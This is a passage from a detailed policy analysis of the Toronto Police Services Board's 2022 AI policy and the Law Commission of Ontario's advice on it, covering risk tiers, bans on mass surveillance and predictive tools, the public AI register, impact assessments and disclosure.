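# The Law Commission of Ontario's Advice on the Toronto Police Artificial Intelligence Policy

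## How the policy was made and where the Commission came in

The Toronto Police Services Board (the Board), a civilian body that sets policy for the Toronto Police Service (the Service), approved *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* on 28 February 2022. The policy governs how the Service may buy and use artificial intelligence (AI). The Service must sort AI tools into five levels of risk, may not use those at the top level, and needs the Board's approval for those at the next two.

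Five months earlier, on 22 September 2021, the Law Commission of Ontario (2021) (the Commission) had sent the Board a six-page letter about an early draft. Nye Thomas, the Commission's executive director, signed the letter. The adopted policy includes some of what he asked for, but not all of it. It is hard to tell whether the Board acted because of him, since no public copy of the early draft has turned up and other bodies were asking for many of the same things that autumn.

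### The Board, the Chief and the Commission

Elected and appointed civilians sit on the Toronto Police Services Board, and the Chief of Police runs the Toronto Police Service. Section 41(1)(a) of Ontario's Police Services Act, which the Board cited in the AI policy, requires the Chief to administer the Service in accordance with the objectives, priorities and policies that the Board establishes. A Board policy is therefore mostly a set of instructions to the Chief. Under the AI policy, for example, the Chief "will" report to the Board before buying certain tools and "will not" deploy certain others. The policy reaches individual officers through the Service's internal rules, which the Chief has to write. The Service published a draft of those rules for comment on 24 November 2022, almost nine months after the Board's vote.

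How well this works depends on the Chief. The journalist John Lorinc, in *Trying to police the way cops use AI-based investigation tools*, an article of March 2022, thought the division of labour elegant on paper and often ignored in practice. He warned against assuming that the Chief would enforce the new policy. (Ontario has since replaced the statute. The Toronto Police Services Board's *Notice of Special Meeting* (2026) cites the Community Safety and Policing Act, 2019, while the AI policy as now posted still cites the older Act and refers in general terms to its successor.)

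The Commission is outside this chain of command. It is an independent law reform agency at Osgoode Hall Law School, part of York University in Toronto, and it publishes research and recommendations. It could advise the Board, but the Board had no duty to follow the advice.

### Clearview AI

Lorinc traced the policy to public anger over Clearview AI, a facial recognition tool that draws on huge numbers of photographs from Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and other public sources. A user could photograph a stranger with a phone and get back a lot of identifying information. The company won over police forces with demonstrations, and press reports in 2019 and 2020 revealed that the Service, the Ontario Provincial Police and many other forces in North America and Europe had used the tool. According to Lorinc, they had no policy governing its use. In 2021 the Privacy Commissioner of Canada confirmed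 that the tool had violated people's privacy.

On its consultation page for the *Use of New Artificial Intelligence Technology Policy*, the Toronto Police Services Board said it was acting because no Ontario legislation fully regulated AI and no comprehensive guidelines existed. The page's example of an "extreme risk" tool was facial recognition software with illegally sourced data that could lead to mass surveillance, which fairly describes what critics saw in Clearview AI. A representative of the company is on the Board's list of people who commented on the draft policy.

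### The Commission's earlier work

In his letter, Thomas cited three Commission reports and said that many of his suggestions came from them. The first, *The Rise and Fall of Algorithms in American Criminal Justice* (October 2020), drew lessons for Canada from the United States, where courts had adopted algorithms that score defendants' risk in bail hearings. Thomas used the American experience as his cautionary example. American agencies had since pulled back many such tools, along with predictive policing software, because nobody had resolved the concerns about racial bias in the police data behind them. The second report, from March 2021, covered legal issues in government AI development.

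The third, *Regulating AI* (Thomas, Chochla and Lindsay, 2021), mattered most. Published that April, it argued that Canada's existing rules on government AI were inadequate and that lawsuits, best practices and piecemeal legislation would not fix them. A lawsuit deals with one person's case, usually after the harm, but the problems the paper described (biased data, opaque decisions, no way to challenge a result) affect whole systems. The federal government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making had been in effect since April 2020, but no province had an equivalent. The paper called this an "extraordinary regulatory gap" and named police services among the public bodies it covered.

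Thomas and colleagues recommended combining binding law with softer instruments, because they thought ethical guidelines alone would fail, being vague and voluntary. They wanted public registers of AI systems, mandatory impact assessments, data standards, audits, independent oversight and real remedies for people harmed by a system, with baseline rules for every government system whatever its risk. They also wanted wide participation in design and deployment, above all by the communities most likely to be affected. Their recommendations were addressed to the governments of Canada and Ontario, but they considered the analysis equally applicable to the police.

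A police board's policy fits this scheme awkwardly. It binds the Chief, so it is more than an ethical guideline, but it is not the legislation that *Regulating AI* called for. Thomas did not raise this point in his letter or ask the Board to press the province for a statute. The Ontario Human Rights Commission did ask the Board to do this in its submission, and it urged extreme caution with high-risk uses until such a law was in force.

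Thomas had been arguing publicly that governments need not wait for AI systems to fail in Canada, because they could already learn from the track record of systems abroad. "The train is coming," he told *Canadian Lawyer* for an article of the same name about *Regulating AI*, and he described public-sector interest in these systems as exploding. His argument assumes that foreign experience applies to Canada. The Commission had fairly good evidence for this on data bias, since Canadian police records also reflect a history of unequal treatment, whatever the differences between the two legal systems.

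### What Thomas advised on process

Thomas opened the letter by commending the Board and the Service for taking up the governance of AI "proactively and publicly", in contrast to places where police had deployed such technology without the public's knowledge. He also acknowledged that the job was difficult. The systems change quickly and range from office software to investigative tools, resources may be short, and any rule has to reconcile technical questions with police operations, legal rights and public accountability.

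Thomas first recommended that the Board and the Service commit to an appropriate process and timeframe, because there was a strong consensus that AI regulation must be deliberative and draw on many disciplines. The goal was a framework covering a tool's whole life, from when the Service first considers it to its evaluation in use. He then went through nine subjects that the policy should address, mostly putting questions and principles to the Board rather than drafting clauses. He said he held back because he understood that the Board would soon circulate a new text, and because he believed that a wide range of people should debate many of the important provisions in public.

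On some of the most contested points, such as which technologies to ban outright and what the police may keep confidential, the Law Commission of Ontario mainly advised the Board to hold a careful public discussion. That is defensible, since a law reform agency has no special authority to decide these questions for Toronto. The drawback is that the Board could easily claim to have followed the advice, because almost any consultation could count as a response.

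The Board did hold a public consultation, but the Commission can hardly take credit for it, because Thomas already expected a public text when he wrote. The draft for public comment, the Toronto Police Services Board's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2021), is dated 8 November 2021, less than seven weeks after his letter. The Board adopted the final policy sixteen weeks after that date. The consultation page records written submissions and a staff presentation at the Board's meeting. It mentions no event at which police, technologists, lawyers and affected communities worked through the hard provisions together, which would have been closer to the deliberation Thomas described.

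Thomas also asked the Board to make public engagement a key principle of the policy. The public draft required the Chief to consult "experts and stakeholders" when writing the assessment procedure. The adopted policy lists whom the Chief must consult, including the Information and Privacy Commissioner, independent human rights, legal and technology experts, and affected communities. It also makes "meaningful engagement" one of nine guiding principles. Thomas had wanted the public involved in design, deployment and evaluation. The adopted policy provides for consultation before the Service acquires a risky tool, and again after deployment if the tool is high-risk. It gives the public no part in design, which the vendor would mostly handle for a purchased product.

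### Who else was advising the Board

The Commission belonged to a small group that saw the policy before the public did. Staff at the Toronto Police Services Board developed the risk-based approach with the Service's chief information officer. They then consulted the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, who oversees the province's access and privacy laws, the Ontario Human Rights Commission, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, the Law Commission and various academics. Of these, the two commissions and the Privacy Commissioner sent written responses before the public phase. The Board thanked all of them and said the public draft reflected their input. That is the best direct evidence that the Commission had some effect, but the Board credited the group and did not say who had changed what.

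More than 40 submissions followed in the public phase, from residents, academics, the telecommunications company TELUS, the Law Union of Ontario and the Service's own equity and human rights unit. LEAF (2021), a legal organisation that works for women's equality, and researchers from the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies digital surveillance, jointly urged precaution, transparency and accountability. *Use of New Artificial Intelligence Technologies Policy* (2021), a submission of 15 December, calls for an algorithm register and for internal and external audits, both close to ideas in the Commission's letter.

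The Commission is not on the Board's list of submitters for this phase. It may not have made a submission, but its absence from the list is not proof. The Board compiled the list automatically, and the list also omits the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (2021), who wrote again on 20 December.

The Board then approved the policy on 28 February 2022, believing it to be the first among Canadian police boards. Other Ontario police bodies have since followed. Global News' *London police latest Ontario force to introduce artificial intelligence framework* reported new rules in London, Ontario, and the York Regional Police Services Board's *Artificial Intelligence Technology Policy* (2026) dates from 18 February 2026.

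### What the surviving texts can show

A full comparison would cover three texts: the early draft that Thomas read, the public draft of November 2021 and the adopted policy. Any change between the first two would have been made in the weeks when the Board had his letter. Without the early draft, its contents can only be inferred from the comments on it. Thomas's letter makes clear that the early draft had four risk categories, a ban on systems that result in mass surveillance and some commitments to public disclosure. The draft had nothing on harm mitigation, meaning the safeguards that each level of risk should trigger.

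That last gap is the best available test of whether Thomas's advice changed the policy. Thomas called mitigation measures a fundamental part of any AI policy and pointed out that the early draft did not mention them. In the public draft, the Toronto Police Services Board told the Chief to set "harm mitigation measures required for each level of risk", so the Board almost certainly added the clause after the early draft. Thomas had asked for it, but the Ontario Human Rights Commission had also asked for mitigation measures tied to each level of risk. It had been working closely with the Law Commission and described its recommendations as informed by their collective work. Thomas's ideas may have reached the Board both directly and through the Human Rights Commission, or both commissions may have drawn on the federal Directive, which Thomas recommended as a model and the Board listed among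 its sources.

Shared wording is limited evidence that the submissions influenced the public draft. Thomas wanted the police to explain how a tool would "improve on current practices", and the same four words appear in the public draft's list of what the Chief must report to the Board. This is the strongest sign of Thomas's influence in the wording, but the phrase is an ordinary one. A more distinctive match involves the Human Rights Commission, which asked the Board to ban any system that "cannot be fully explainable in its behaviour". The public draft uses that phrase to describe a high-risk tool, one level below a ban. Most likely, the phrase was already in the early draft and the Human Rights Commission was asking the Board to move it up a level. The wording shared with Thomas's letter could also have come from the early draft.

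It is even harder to credit him with changes between the public draft and the adopted policy, because by then the Toronto Police Services Board had dozens of other submissions. The staff report for the meeting of 28 February 2022 would help, since it describes the Board's changes and discusses suggestions it did not take up, but no public copy has turned up either. In its summary, the Board mentioned fuller guiding principles, clearer guidance on consultation, improved risk categories, better definitions and stronger monitoring after deployment, again without naming who had asked for what. The policy now posted also includes amendments of 11 January 2024, so not every difference from the public draft dates from the original vote.

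Omissions are easier to interpret. If Thomas asked for something that is in neither the public draft nor the adopted policy, the Board did not take the advice, whatever the early draft contained. Lorinc found that the Board had similarly left out the Privacy Commissioner's call for secure and anonymous whistle-blowing by members of the Service.

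## Risk categories and prohibited technologies

Thomas considered a sliding scale of risk good practice but warned that the rules separating its levels are "important and often controversial". The Law Commission of Ontario asked in its letter that the policy specify the categories, the criteria for placing a tool in each, who decides the rating and what follows from it. The adopted policy covers all four, but it is weakest on who decides, because the police mostly rate their own tools.

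### The five categories

The early draft had four categories, from extreme risk to low risk. The public draft added a fifth, minimal risk, which Thomas had not asked for. The categories in the Toronto Police Services Board's current text work as follows.

| Category | What places a tool there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme | No qualified person checks the output; mass surveillance; a risk to life from slowing an operator's reactions; likely harm from bias or other flaws despite mitigation; prediction of who will offend; data from street checks; data from an illegal or unknown source | The Service may not buy or use the tool, and must stop using any it already has |
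| High | Data of poor, biased or unknown quality; training data that malicious actors could influence; biometrics linked to personal information; possible use in identifying people for arrest, detention or questioning; advice on where to send police resources; no independent validation of an otherwise moderate-risk tool; behaviour that nobody can fully explain | The Board must approve the tool first; the Chief monitors it for 24 months after full deployment and reviews it at least every two years |
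| Moderate | The person checking the output may have difficulty spotting bias or errors; training data comes from the Service's existing records | The Board must approve the tool first; the Chief monitors it for 12 months and reviews it at least every five years |
| Low | None of the above, but the tool helps with administrative decisions about members of the public | The Chief informs the Board and explains the rating |
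| Minimal | Everything else | No report to the Board |

These lists are minimums, so the Chief may add criteria.

The Toronto Police Services Board's consultation page gave two examples of lower-risk technology: software that transcribes audio from body-worn cameras (low risk) and a translation engine for the Service's website (minimal risk). In *Submission to the Toronto Police Services Board's Use of New Artificial Intelligence Technologies Policy*, the joint text from LEAF and the Citizen Lab researchers, Thomasen, Dunn and Robertson (2021) doubted that transcription was low risk. Such software can mistranscribe people who speak vernacular English, particularly those from racially marginalised communities, and the mistakes may affect the evidence.

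The Public Interest Advocacy Centre (2021), an Ottawa organisation that campaigns for stronger privacy protection, found no clear line between low and minimal risk in the public draft. It also thought the low category was far too broad, since it covered tools that helped officers make almost any kind of decision about members of the public. The Centre wanted those tools rated at least moderate. In the adopted policy, the Board added the word "administrative", so low-risk tools are now those that help with administrative decisions. This may have opened a gap, because minimal risk covers any tool that fits no other category. A tool that helps with another kind of decision about a person, and meets none of the higher criteria, would be minimal risk, and the Chief would not have to report it. Few tools would fit this description, and the Board is very unlikely to have intended the gap, because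 its consultation page described minimal-risk tools as not involved in decisions about the public.

The critics disagreed about what kind of criteria the Board should use. The Centre wanted concrete descriptions of the systems at each level, to leave the police less discretion. It cited the Bridges case, in which the Court of Appeal of England and Wales found that the law gave South Wales Police too much freedom over where, and on whom, to use automated facial recognition. (The Centre mistakenly attributed the decision to the European Court of Human Rights.) In *The Toronto Police Services Board's Public Consultation*, Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, Patricia Kosseim (2021), wanted the categories to be based on the type, severity and likelihood of harm rather than on applications. She also wanted assessors to consider the combined effect of several systems.

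The Board leaned toward the Centre's approach. The criteria in the adopted policy are still mostly a list of features, though the policy also refers to each tool's "potential to cause harm", a phrase that was missing from the public draft and is close to what Thomasen and colleagues had requested. One advantage of a list over estimates of severity and likelihood is that outsiders can check a rating against it.

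Critics also disagreed about systems that nobody can fully explain. The Public Interest Advocacy Centre wanted them banned, arguing that if the Chief cannot explain how a tool works, the Board has no basis for approving it. Kosseim would have treated poor explainability as making other risks worse, with a minimum standard for every risk level. The Board kept such systems in the high-risk category. Under its demanding definition of explainability, users must understand why a system produced a result and how different inputs would have changed it, so a ban would probably have excluded a lot of modern machine learning.

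### Who decides on the rating

The policy requires the Chief to assess a new AI tool and give it an initial risk rating before the Service seeks money for it, acquires it or puts it to a new use. The Board then sees the reasoning for high-, moderate- and low-risk ratings. Members of the public can raise concerns through the Board's website, and if the Board's executive director thinks a concern probably shows that a rating is too low, the Board must be told at the earliest opportunity.

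The Chief has to report feedback from the Privacy Commissioner, independent experts and affected communities only for tools that the Service has already rated as high or moderate risk. A tool wrongly rated as low risk therefore never reaches the people most likely to notice the mistake. Thomasen and colleagues had recommended consulting experts during the risk analysis of every new tool, which would have avoided this problem.

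Under the Service's draft procedure of November 2022, an Artificial Intelligence Technology Committee made up entirely of Service personnel would determine risk. *Feedback on Artificial Intelligence Procedures*, a response to that draft, called the committee unfit for purpose, partly because it would set its own mandate and decide alone whether to involve outsiders. The Toronto Police Services Board (2024) listed the new procedure, 17-14, on its agenda for 31 May 2024, 27 months after adopting the policy.

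Thomas had not proposed anyone for the job, but he asked the Board to say who would do it and to make sure that many people took part in discussing the categories. The Board did say who would do it, which followed his advice on that point but did not solve the underlying problem.

### The ban on mass surveillance

Thomas cited the early draft's ban on mass surveillance as an example of a short rule that leaves much undefined. He called the ban appropriate but asked about its scope, which technologies it would include and whether it had exceptions. He compared it with the European Commission's 2021 proposal for AI rules, which would prohibit police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public places. Its exceptions included searching for a missing child, preventing a specific and imminent terrorist threat, and pursuing suspects in serious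 crimes.

The Toronto Police Services Board's public draft banned mass surveillance, which it defined as "indiscriminate covert monitoring" of a population or a significant component of one. Thomasen and colleagues pointed out that this narrow ban would not cover openly monitoring everyone or secretly monitoring a large group that the police had selected. They added that mass surveillance does not always require collecting new data, because software can analyse far more of an organisation's existing records than people could.

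The Board removed "indiscriminate" and "covert" from the description of monitoring and extended the ban to the analysis of "indiscriminately collected data" on a population or a significant component of one. It did not adopt another of the Law Commission's proposals, to treat mass data collection as an extreme risk in its own right.

These changes answer much of Thomas's question about scope. The public draft would not have banned a network of clearly signposted street cameras that followed everyone in the city, but the adopted policy does. The ban also has no exceptions, so on paper it is stricter than the European proposal. But the European proposal named a technology and a setting, whereas Toronto's ban depends on how many people make up "a significant component of a population", which the policy does not define. If the police wanted to use live facial recognition at one subway station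 for an afternoon to find a missing child, the European proposal would allow it where strictly necessary. Toronto's ban would apply only if the station's passengers were numerous enough to count as a significant component of a population, and the Chief would be the first to decide whether they were.

Licence plate readers, an even more ordinary example, read the plate of every passing car, which could count as monitoring a large part of the population. The Toronto Police Service rates them as low risk. For the readers on front-line police vehicles, it says it does not keep plates that aren't on its list.

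Thomas also called for a thoughtful public discussion of "red line" technologies, those with risks so pervasive and systemic that the Board should rule them out in advance. The Board invited written comments on its prohibited list, but the final list bans certain effects, purposes and sources of data rather than named technologies. A vendor therefore cannot avoid the ban by renaming a product. But someone still has to decide whether the ban applies to each product, which a red line is largely meant to make unnecessary.

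### Predicting crime and identifying suspects

The largest addition to the prohibited list covers any application that predicts how likely a person or group is to offend or reoffend. The public draft had no similar ban. The Board went further than Thomas, who had described the American retreat from predictive policing and bail risk scores without asking for a ban, and the Public Interest Advocacy Centre, which had asked the Board to rate such predictions as high risk.

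Kate Robertson, one of the lawyers behind the LEAF and Citizen Lab submission, told Lorinc in March 2022 that the policy seemed to ban the kind of commercial predictive policing software once popular in cities like Los Angeles. The policy's text supports her reading for software that scores people. But software that forecasts where crimes will happen comes under the criterion on allocating policing resources, so the Service may use it with the Board's approval.

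The adopted wording is still stricter than the public draft, which had placed tools that suggest "an allocation of resources" at moderate risk. That did not fit well with the Board's consultation page, which gave a system that recommends where to deploy units to suppress crime as an example of high risk, and a traffic system that recommends where to send officers as an example of medium risk. Under the adopted wording, both are high risk.

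Thomasen and colleagues wanted a ban on tools that use historic police data to justify sending more officers to an area. They were concerned that such tools repeat past over-policing of particular neighbourhoods, however accurate the software is. Kosseim explained that when a system directs more attention to a community, the police may uncover more crime there than in places they watch less. The new records can then make the original forecast look correct. This is a good argument for a ban, or at least for close scrutiny of the tools' training data, because an accuracy test that uses the same records would not reveal the problem.

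The Board also added a high-risk criterion for systems that "could be used to assist in the identification of individuals" for arrest, detention or questioning. It did not ban biometric tools, which link physical or behavioural features to a person's identity. Facial recognition remained the policy's example of a high-risk use, even though Thomasen and colleagues had warned that it is less accurate on Black faces and has led to wrongful arrests.

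A ban on all biometrics would have ended the Service's use of NeoFace Reveal, which compares images of suspects with booking photographs, and probably its computerised fingerprint matching. Those are practical reasons for refusing a complete ban, but not for refusing a narrower ban on live facial recognition.

### Historic and biased police data

Thomas expected trouble the first time a Canadian police service proposed to train a high-risk system on racialised historic data. He asked the Board and the Service to say publicly whether and how they would use such data, and how they would mitigate its bias if they could. He wanted disclosure and discussion and left the outcome open, so the Public Interest Advocacy Centre overstated his position when it took him to be recommending a moratorium on tools that use biased data.

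The Board bans tools that use data from street checks, often called carding, in which officers stop people who are not suspected of a particular crime and record information about them. The current policy classifies any such tool as an extreme risk, whether the data was collected under the Board's rules for street checks or comes from contact records that predate those rules.

It is unclear when this ban began, because the posted text includes the January 2024 amendments. Robertson told Lorinc in March 2022 that the policy seemed to let the Service train AI on its own data, and Lorinc's article gave carding as an example of the contentious ways police had collected that data. If they were right about carding, the Board must have added the ban later.

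The ban more likely dates from February 2022. The Toronto Police Services Board's *Police Board to hold Hybrid Public meeting on January 11, 2024* describes the proposed amendment as a narrower definition of AI technology, and so does the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Update on the Implementation of the Board's Policy on Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2024), a letter written the day before the meeting. Neither mentions street checks. Only the original February 2022 text could confirm the date, and it has not been found. Robertson's broader point holds even with the ban in place, since the Service may still train tools on other police records.

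The Toronto Police Service's policy treats training on existing Service data as a moderate risk and training on data "known or thought to" carry bias as a high risk. These categories overlap more than the wording suggests. As the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario noted, the Ontario Human Rights Commission reported in December 2023 that the Service charged Black people at a disproportionately high rate, and that their cases were less likely to end in conviction. Given that finding, it is hard to see how a tool trained on the Service's charge records could be only a moderate risk.

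The Public Interest Advocacy Centre found it inconsistent to ban a system that is likely to cause harm through bias while permitting biased data. The Board's position is not quite contradictory, because the ban applies when harm is likely despite mitigation, and developers can sometimes correct for flaws in data. But it relies heavily on the Service's ability to tell whether the correction worked.

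Kosseim observed that training data may accurately record an unfair situation, and she asked the Board to define bias by its outcome, whatever the cause. The adopted definition still refers to output affected by "flaws" in the design, the training data or the learning process. Someone could argue that accurate records of unequal policing contain no flaw, so a tool that reproduces them is unbiased.

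### Safeguards for each level

The federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which Thomas uses as a model for harm mitigation, itself sets out the safeguards for each level of risk, so anyone can read it to find out what a given system requires. According to the Public Interest Advocacy Centre, the Directive requires a qualified expert to review a system, with stricter peer review as the potential impact increases. At the highest level, it also requires recurring training and a way to verify that staff have completed it.

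Toronto's policy instead requires the Chief to set the measures in the Service's procedure and gives only "training" and "contingency planning" as examples. The Centre objected to this in December 2021, quoting Thomas. In the adopted policy, the Board changed only "harm mitigation" to "risk mitigation" in this clause, so it had heard the objection and rejected it.

The policy's approval and monitoring requirements become stricter as risk rises, and the Chief must give the Board a mitigation plan for every high- or moderate-risk tool. The public draft described this plan in a single line, but the adopted policy requires it to address biased policing, privacy, chilling effects on free expression and misuse of information, and to provide for audits and for notifying the Privacy Commissioner of serious breaches. However, the required contents are the same for high and moderate risk, and the Board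 must judge case by case whether a plan is good enough.

Leaving the details to the Chief makes them easier to update as the technology changes, but it also means that the organisation acquiring the tools writes its own safeguards. *Feedback on Artificial Intelligence Procedures* criticised the Service's draft for paying too little attention to bias and not mentioning harm.

### A hard case: BriefCam

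BriefCam is a video search tool that the Toronto Police Service lists as low risk and in testing. According to the Service, the tool quickly scans large video files and flags specified objects or licence plates, and an investigator then reviews the video at those points and decides what to do next.

That rating seems inconsistent with the policy. A low-risk tool must help with administrative decisions, but searching video evidence is part of a criminal investigation. A low-risk tool must also meet none of the criteria for higher risk levels. One of these covers tools that "could be used to assist" in identifying someone for questioning or arrest, even if the software does not make the identification itself. BriefCam meets this criterion because an investigator who uses it to find a particular car could trace the owner and then question or arrest that person.

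An investigator can easily dismiss a false match by looking at the flagged clip, but one who watches only the flagged clips will never know if the software missed the car. This fits the moderate-risk criterion that people may have difficulty identifying the system's failures. The extreme category probably does not apply to footage gathered for a single case, but it might if the Service ran BriefCam on months of recordings from cameras across the city.

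On this reading, BriefCam is a high-risk tool, and the Service needs the Board's approval to use it, even for a trial. The Board has made no such finding, but the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario reached the same conclusion in January 2024 because BriefCam could help identify people for arrest, detention or questioning. The letter also applied that reasoning to fingerprint matching and to both of the Service's licence plate systems, and recommended that the Board have the Service rate all four as high risk or reassess them. The Service's published list still rates them as low risk.

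The best defence of the Service is that the criterion, taken literally, covers almost any software detectives use, including fingerprint systems police have relied on for decades. If all of it went to the Board, routine cases could take attention away from the difficult ones. If that is the concern, the Board could amend the criterion in public.

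## Public disclosure, impact assessments and evidence in court

Outsiders could dispute BriefCam's rating only because the Service had disclosed that it used the tool. In its letter, the Law Commission of Ontario treated this kind of disclosure as one of two separate problems. The police must decide how to tell people that a system exists, which they could do by naming it on a website. They must also decide what else to tell people about the system, such as where its training data came from.

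Thomas strongly recommended an AI register, a public list of the AI systems an organisation uses, with basic facts about each. He found it harder to decide what else to disclose about each system, especially for police. As a starting point, he wanted the Service to publish an impact assessment for each higher-risk tool, a structured study of its purpose, benefits, risks and safeguards. He also saw compelling reasons for very broad disclosure about many police systems, particularly their training data, because of the history of racialised data in criminal justice. Still, he accepted that the police might have legitimate operational reasons to keep parts of a system confidential, without specifying which parts.

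### The AI register

The Toronto Police Services Board's public draft already included something close to a register. The Chief would have to post a list of the Service's high-, moderate- and low-risk AI tools by December 2024 and keep it up to date. The early draft may have had the same clause, but then Thomas would have had less reason to recommend a register so strongly.

In the adopted policy, the Toronto Police Services Board told the Chief to post the list "immediately". The entry for a high- or moderate-risk tool must give its name and maker, its purpose, how the Service uses it, what information it collects, and who can be expected to use it or in what circumstances. The Board also added a requirement to post every report the Chief has sent the Board about the tool. This is a bigger improvement than the earlier deadline, because those reports must cover accuracy, training data and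 risks. An entry for a low-risk tool needs only the name, the maker and a brief description such as "speech-to-text". Minimal-risk tools have no entry.

Leaving minimal-risk tools off the list is consistent with the Commission's earlier work. In *Regulating AI*, Thomas and colleagues saw little need to post information about systems that affect nobody's rights or interests. But a tool that the Service wrongly rated as minimal risk would also be left off. Anyone can raise a concern about a specific tool through the Toronto Police Services Board's web page, *Concerns pertaining to Artificial Intelligence technologies used by the Service*, but only if they know the tool exists.

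Despite the word "immediately", the Board did not receive the inventory until its meeting on 11 January 2024, more than 22 months after it adopted the policy. The policy explains some of the delay, since it gave the Chief until December 2024 to finish assessing tools already in use, and a tool needs a rating before it can be listed. Still, the Service could have posted entries one at a time. According to Ricochet Media, the Service had used the facial recognition tool NeoFace Reveal since 2018. The policy lists facial recognition as an example of high risk, so the Service could have posted that entry almost at once.

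On 22 June 2026, the Toronto Police Service listed six tools, the five from the January 2024 inventory plus the Toronto Non-Emergency Tool (TNET). Only NeoFace Reveal was listed as high risk. The fingerprint system and a licence plate reader for parking enforcement were listed as low risk, as were three tools in testing or pilot: a plate reader for front-line vehicles, BriefCam and TNET.

The Service may have adopted very little AI in that time, but it can list only the AI it knows about. In *Audit of the Toronto Police Service's Information Technology Governance*, Toronto's Auditor General, Anderson (2026), found that vendors were adding AI features to their software, which made access to AI harder to control. She also found that the Service had limited technical means of stopping members from using unauthorised AI tools and did not actively monitor for such use. These findings make a short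 list weak evidence that the Service uses little AI, though they don't prove that a tool is missing, and an office chatbot might not meet the policy's definition of AI.

The page also has gaps. The fingerprint entry does not name the manufacturer, which the policy requires even for low-risk tools. Ricochet Media identified the manufacturer as Idemia. The page describes the Chief's procedure for assessing AI as still in development, although a list the Toronto Police Service (2026) published in February dates the procedure to 25 June 2024. Someone evidently updated the page to add TNET without correcting that description.

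Some low-risk entries go well beyond the required brief description. According to the TNET entry, the tool gathers basic information from non-emergency callers, then offers guidance, refers them to online reporting, transfers them to a partner agency or decides that an operator should take the call. If it detects an emergency, it transfers the caller to 9-1-1.

This is enough for a reader to question the low rating. The policy bans any tool if no qualified person evaluates its recommendations before "consequential action". If TNET failed to recognise an emergency, it could send the caller to a web form without anyone checking. The Service might reply that referring someone to a web form is not consequential, or that callers can always ask for a person. To judge either reply, a reader would need to know how often TNET misses emergencies and what happens when it does, but the entry includes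 neither.

### The 2024 change to the definition of AI

The register covers only what the policy counts as AI. The core definition includes products that collect or use information about members of the public and use "automated analytical problem-solving models" to assist or replace Service members in making decisions. Under the Toronto Police Services Board's public draft, anything that required a privacy impact assessment before use also counted as AI.

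At a meeting in January 2024, the Toronto Police Services Board received the inventory and considered dropping the catch-all. The stated reason was that the broad definition had captured no relevant application that the core definition missed, so using only the core definition would save resources. The policy now posted no longer includes the catch-all.

The saving is a fair consideration, but the argument is partly circular. The catch-all meant that nobody had to decide whether a tool that affected privacy was AI, yet someone had to decide this to conclude that the catch-all had added nothing "relevant". That conclusion also applied only to the software the Service had at the time, which could change.

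Kosseim, writing for the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario the day before the meeting, asked the Service to document how it decides that a privacy-affecting technology is not AI. She also asked it to re-evaluate such technologies regularly, because existing software can acquire AI functions "potentially without the full knowledge of its users". She did not ask the Board to keep the old definition, but she considered it best practice to publish details of privacy-affecting police technology whether or not it uses AI. Anderson's finding about vendors, two years later, suggests she was right to worry about updates.

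The Board has agreed to review the AI policy by the fourth quarter of 2027, after Anderson recommended that it consider non-policing uses of AI and set a shorter review cycle. The policy already requires a review at least once every three years. Even if the January 2024 amendment counts as a review, the next one is due by January 2027, so a review in the fourth quarter of that year would be late.

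### Impact assessments

The Law Commission of Ontario wanted impact assessments to be mandatory, detailed and transparent. The adopted policy does best on making them mandatory. The Service's procedure must set the minimum risk and privacy analysis for each risk level, and the initial rating comes before the Service seeks funds. The federal Directive requires officials to complete their assessment before a system goes into production, but by then a department may already have paid for it.

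For high- and moderate-risk tools, the policy also requires a lot of detail. The Chief's report to the Board must cover:

- the need for the tool, its intended use and its cost
- the legal authority for collecting personal information
- how the tool works, including the source of any training data, and evidence that it is accurate and secure
- the vendor's record on data security and ethics
- the results of privacy and other assessments, and the feedback from consultations
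- possible unintended consequences, including disproportionate effects on groups that the Human Rights Code protects
- a plan to mitigate the risks, and indicators for checking whether the tool works as intended

The public draft's version of this list did not include the source of the training data. Its addition fits Thomas's concern about data, but the Commission wanted much more. *Regulating AI* called for extensive disclosure for systems with significant effects, including the training data, the factors a tool uses and their weights, the thresholds behind its scores, and validation results. It acknowledged that many officials feared people would use such information to game the system. That fear is more reasonable for a fraud detector than for a tool like NeoFace Reveal, where a suspect could do little with the results of an accuracy test.

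The Public Interest Advocacy Centre (PIAC) objected that the public draft did not clearly indicate how much the public would learn about the details of the Chief's report. The Board fixed this in the adopted policy, under which it considers all such reports in its regular public meetings, except for information that is confidential under applicable law, which goes into a separate attachment.

The result is still not a standard published assessment. As Thomas and colleagues described it, the federal assessment has about 60 set questions, such as whether the algorithm is a trade secret, whether the system's impact is reversible and whether people will be able to challenge a decision. The answers determine an impact level, and the department must publish the final assessment. Readers can compare two systems question by question and see which answers led to each impact level.

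Toronto's policy gives the Chief a list of subjects to cover, which makes it easier to describe a tool's strengths at length and its weaknesses briefly. The policy also requires the Service to publish a "detailed risk assessment tool" along with its procedure. If the Service also published each completed assessment, the two systems would be fairly similar. In June 2026, the Toronto Police Service's AI page listed public comments on the draft procedure but did not list the finished procedure.

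The Chief's report also doesn't have to explain how a person could challenge a decision made with the tool's help, which Thomas and colleagues wanted in every assessment. Low-risk tools need no report, which exempts every tool on the Service's list except NeoFace Reveal. The Ontario Human Rights Commission said in *Approval of high-risk technologies under the Toronto Police Services Board's Policy* (2024) that it knew of no public assessment of NeoFace Reveal.

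An assessment is also of little use if nobody acts on it. Anderson found that, for five police systems holding personal data, the Service had no documents showing that it had dealt with all the privacy assessment findings before launch. The unfinished or undocumented work included setting retention periods for personal information, assessing security threats and training staff. Managers told her that they had too few people and no established controls to halt a launch. In its formal response, the Service maintained that it either fixes or accepts such risks before launch, and it agreed to keep better records, probably by the end of 2028. Anderson did not identify the five systems as AI, so her finding concerns how the Service handles privacy assessments in general. It is a good argument for publishing the assessments, since outside readers could have asked about these gaps before she did.

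### Public engagement and confidentiality

Before deploying a new AI tool, even a low-risk one, that collects data about the public or assists with decisions about them, the Chief must carry out a public engagement strategy proportionate to the risk. But the strategy's purpose is to "transparently inform the public", which the Chief could do with a press release. PIAC called the clause nebulous when it appeared in the public draft, but the Board kept the wording.

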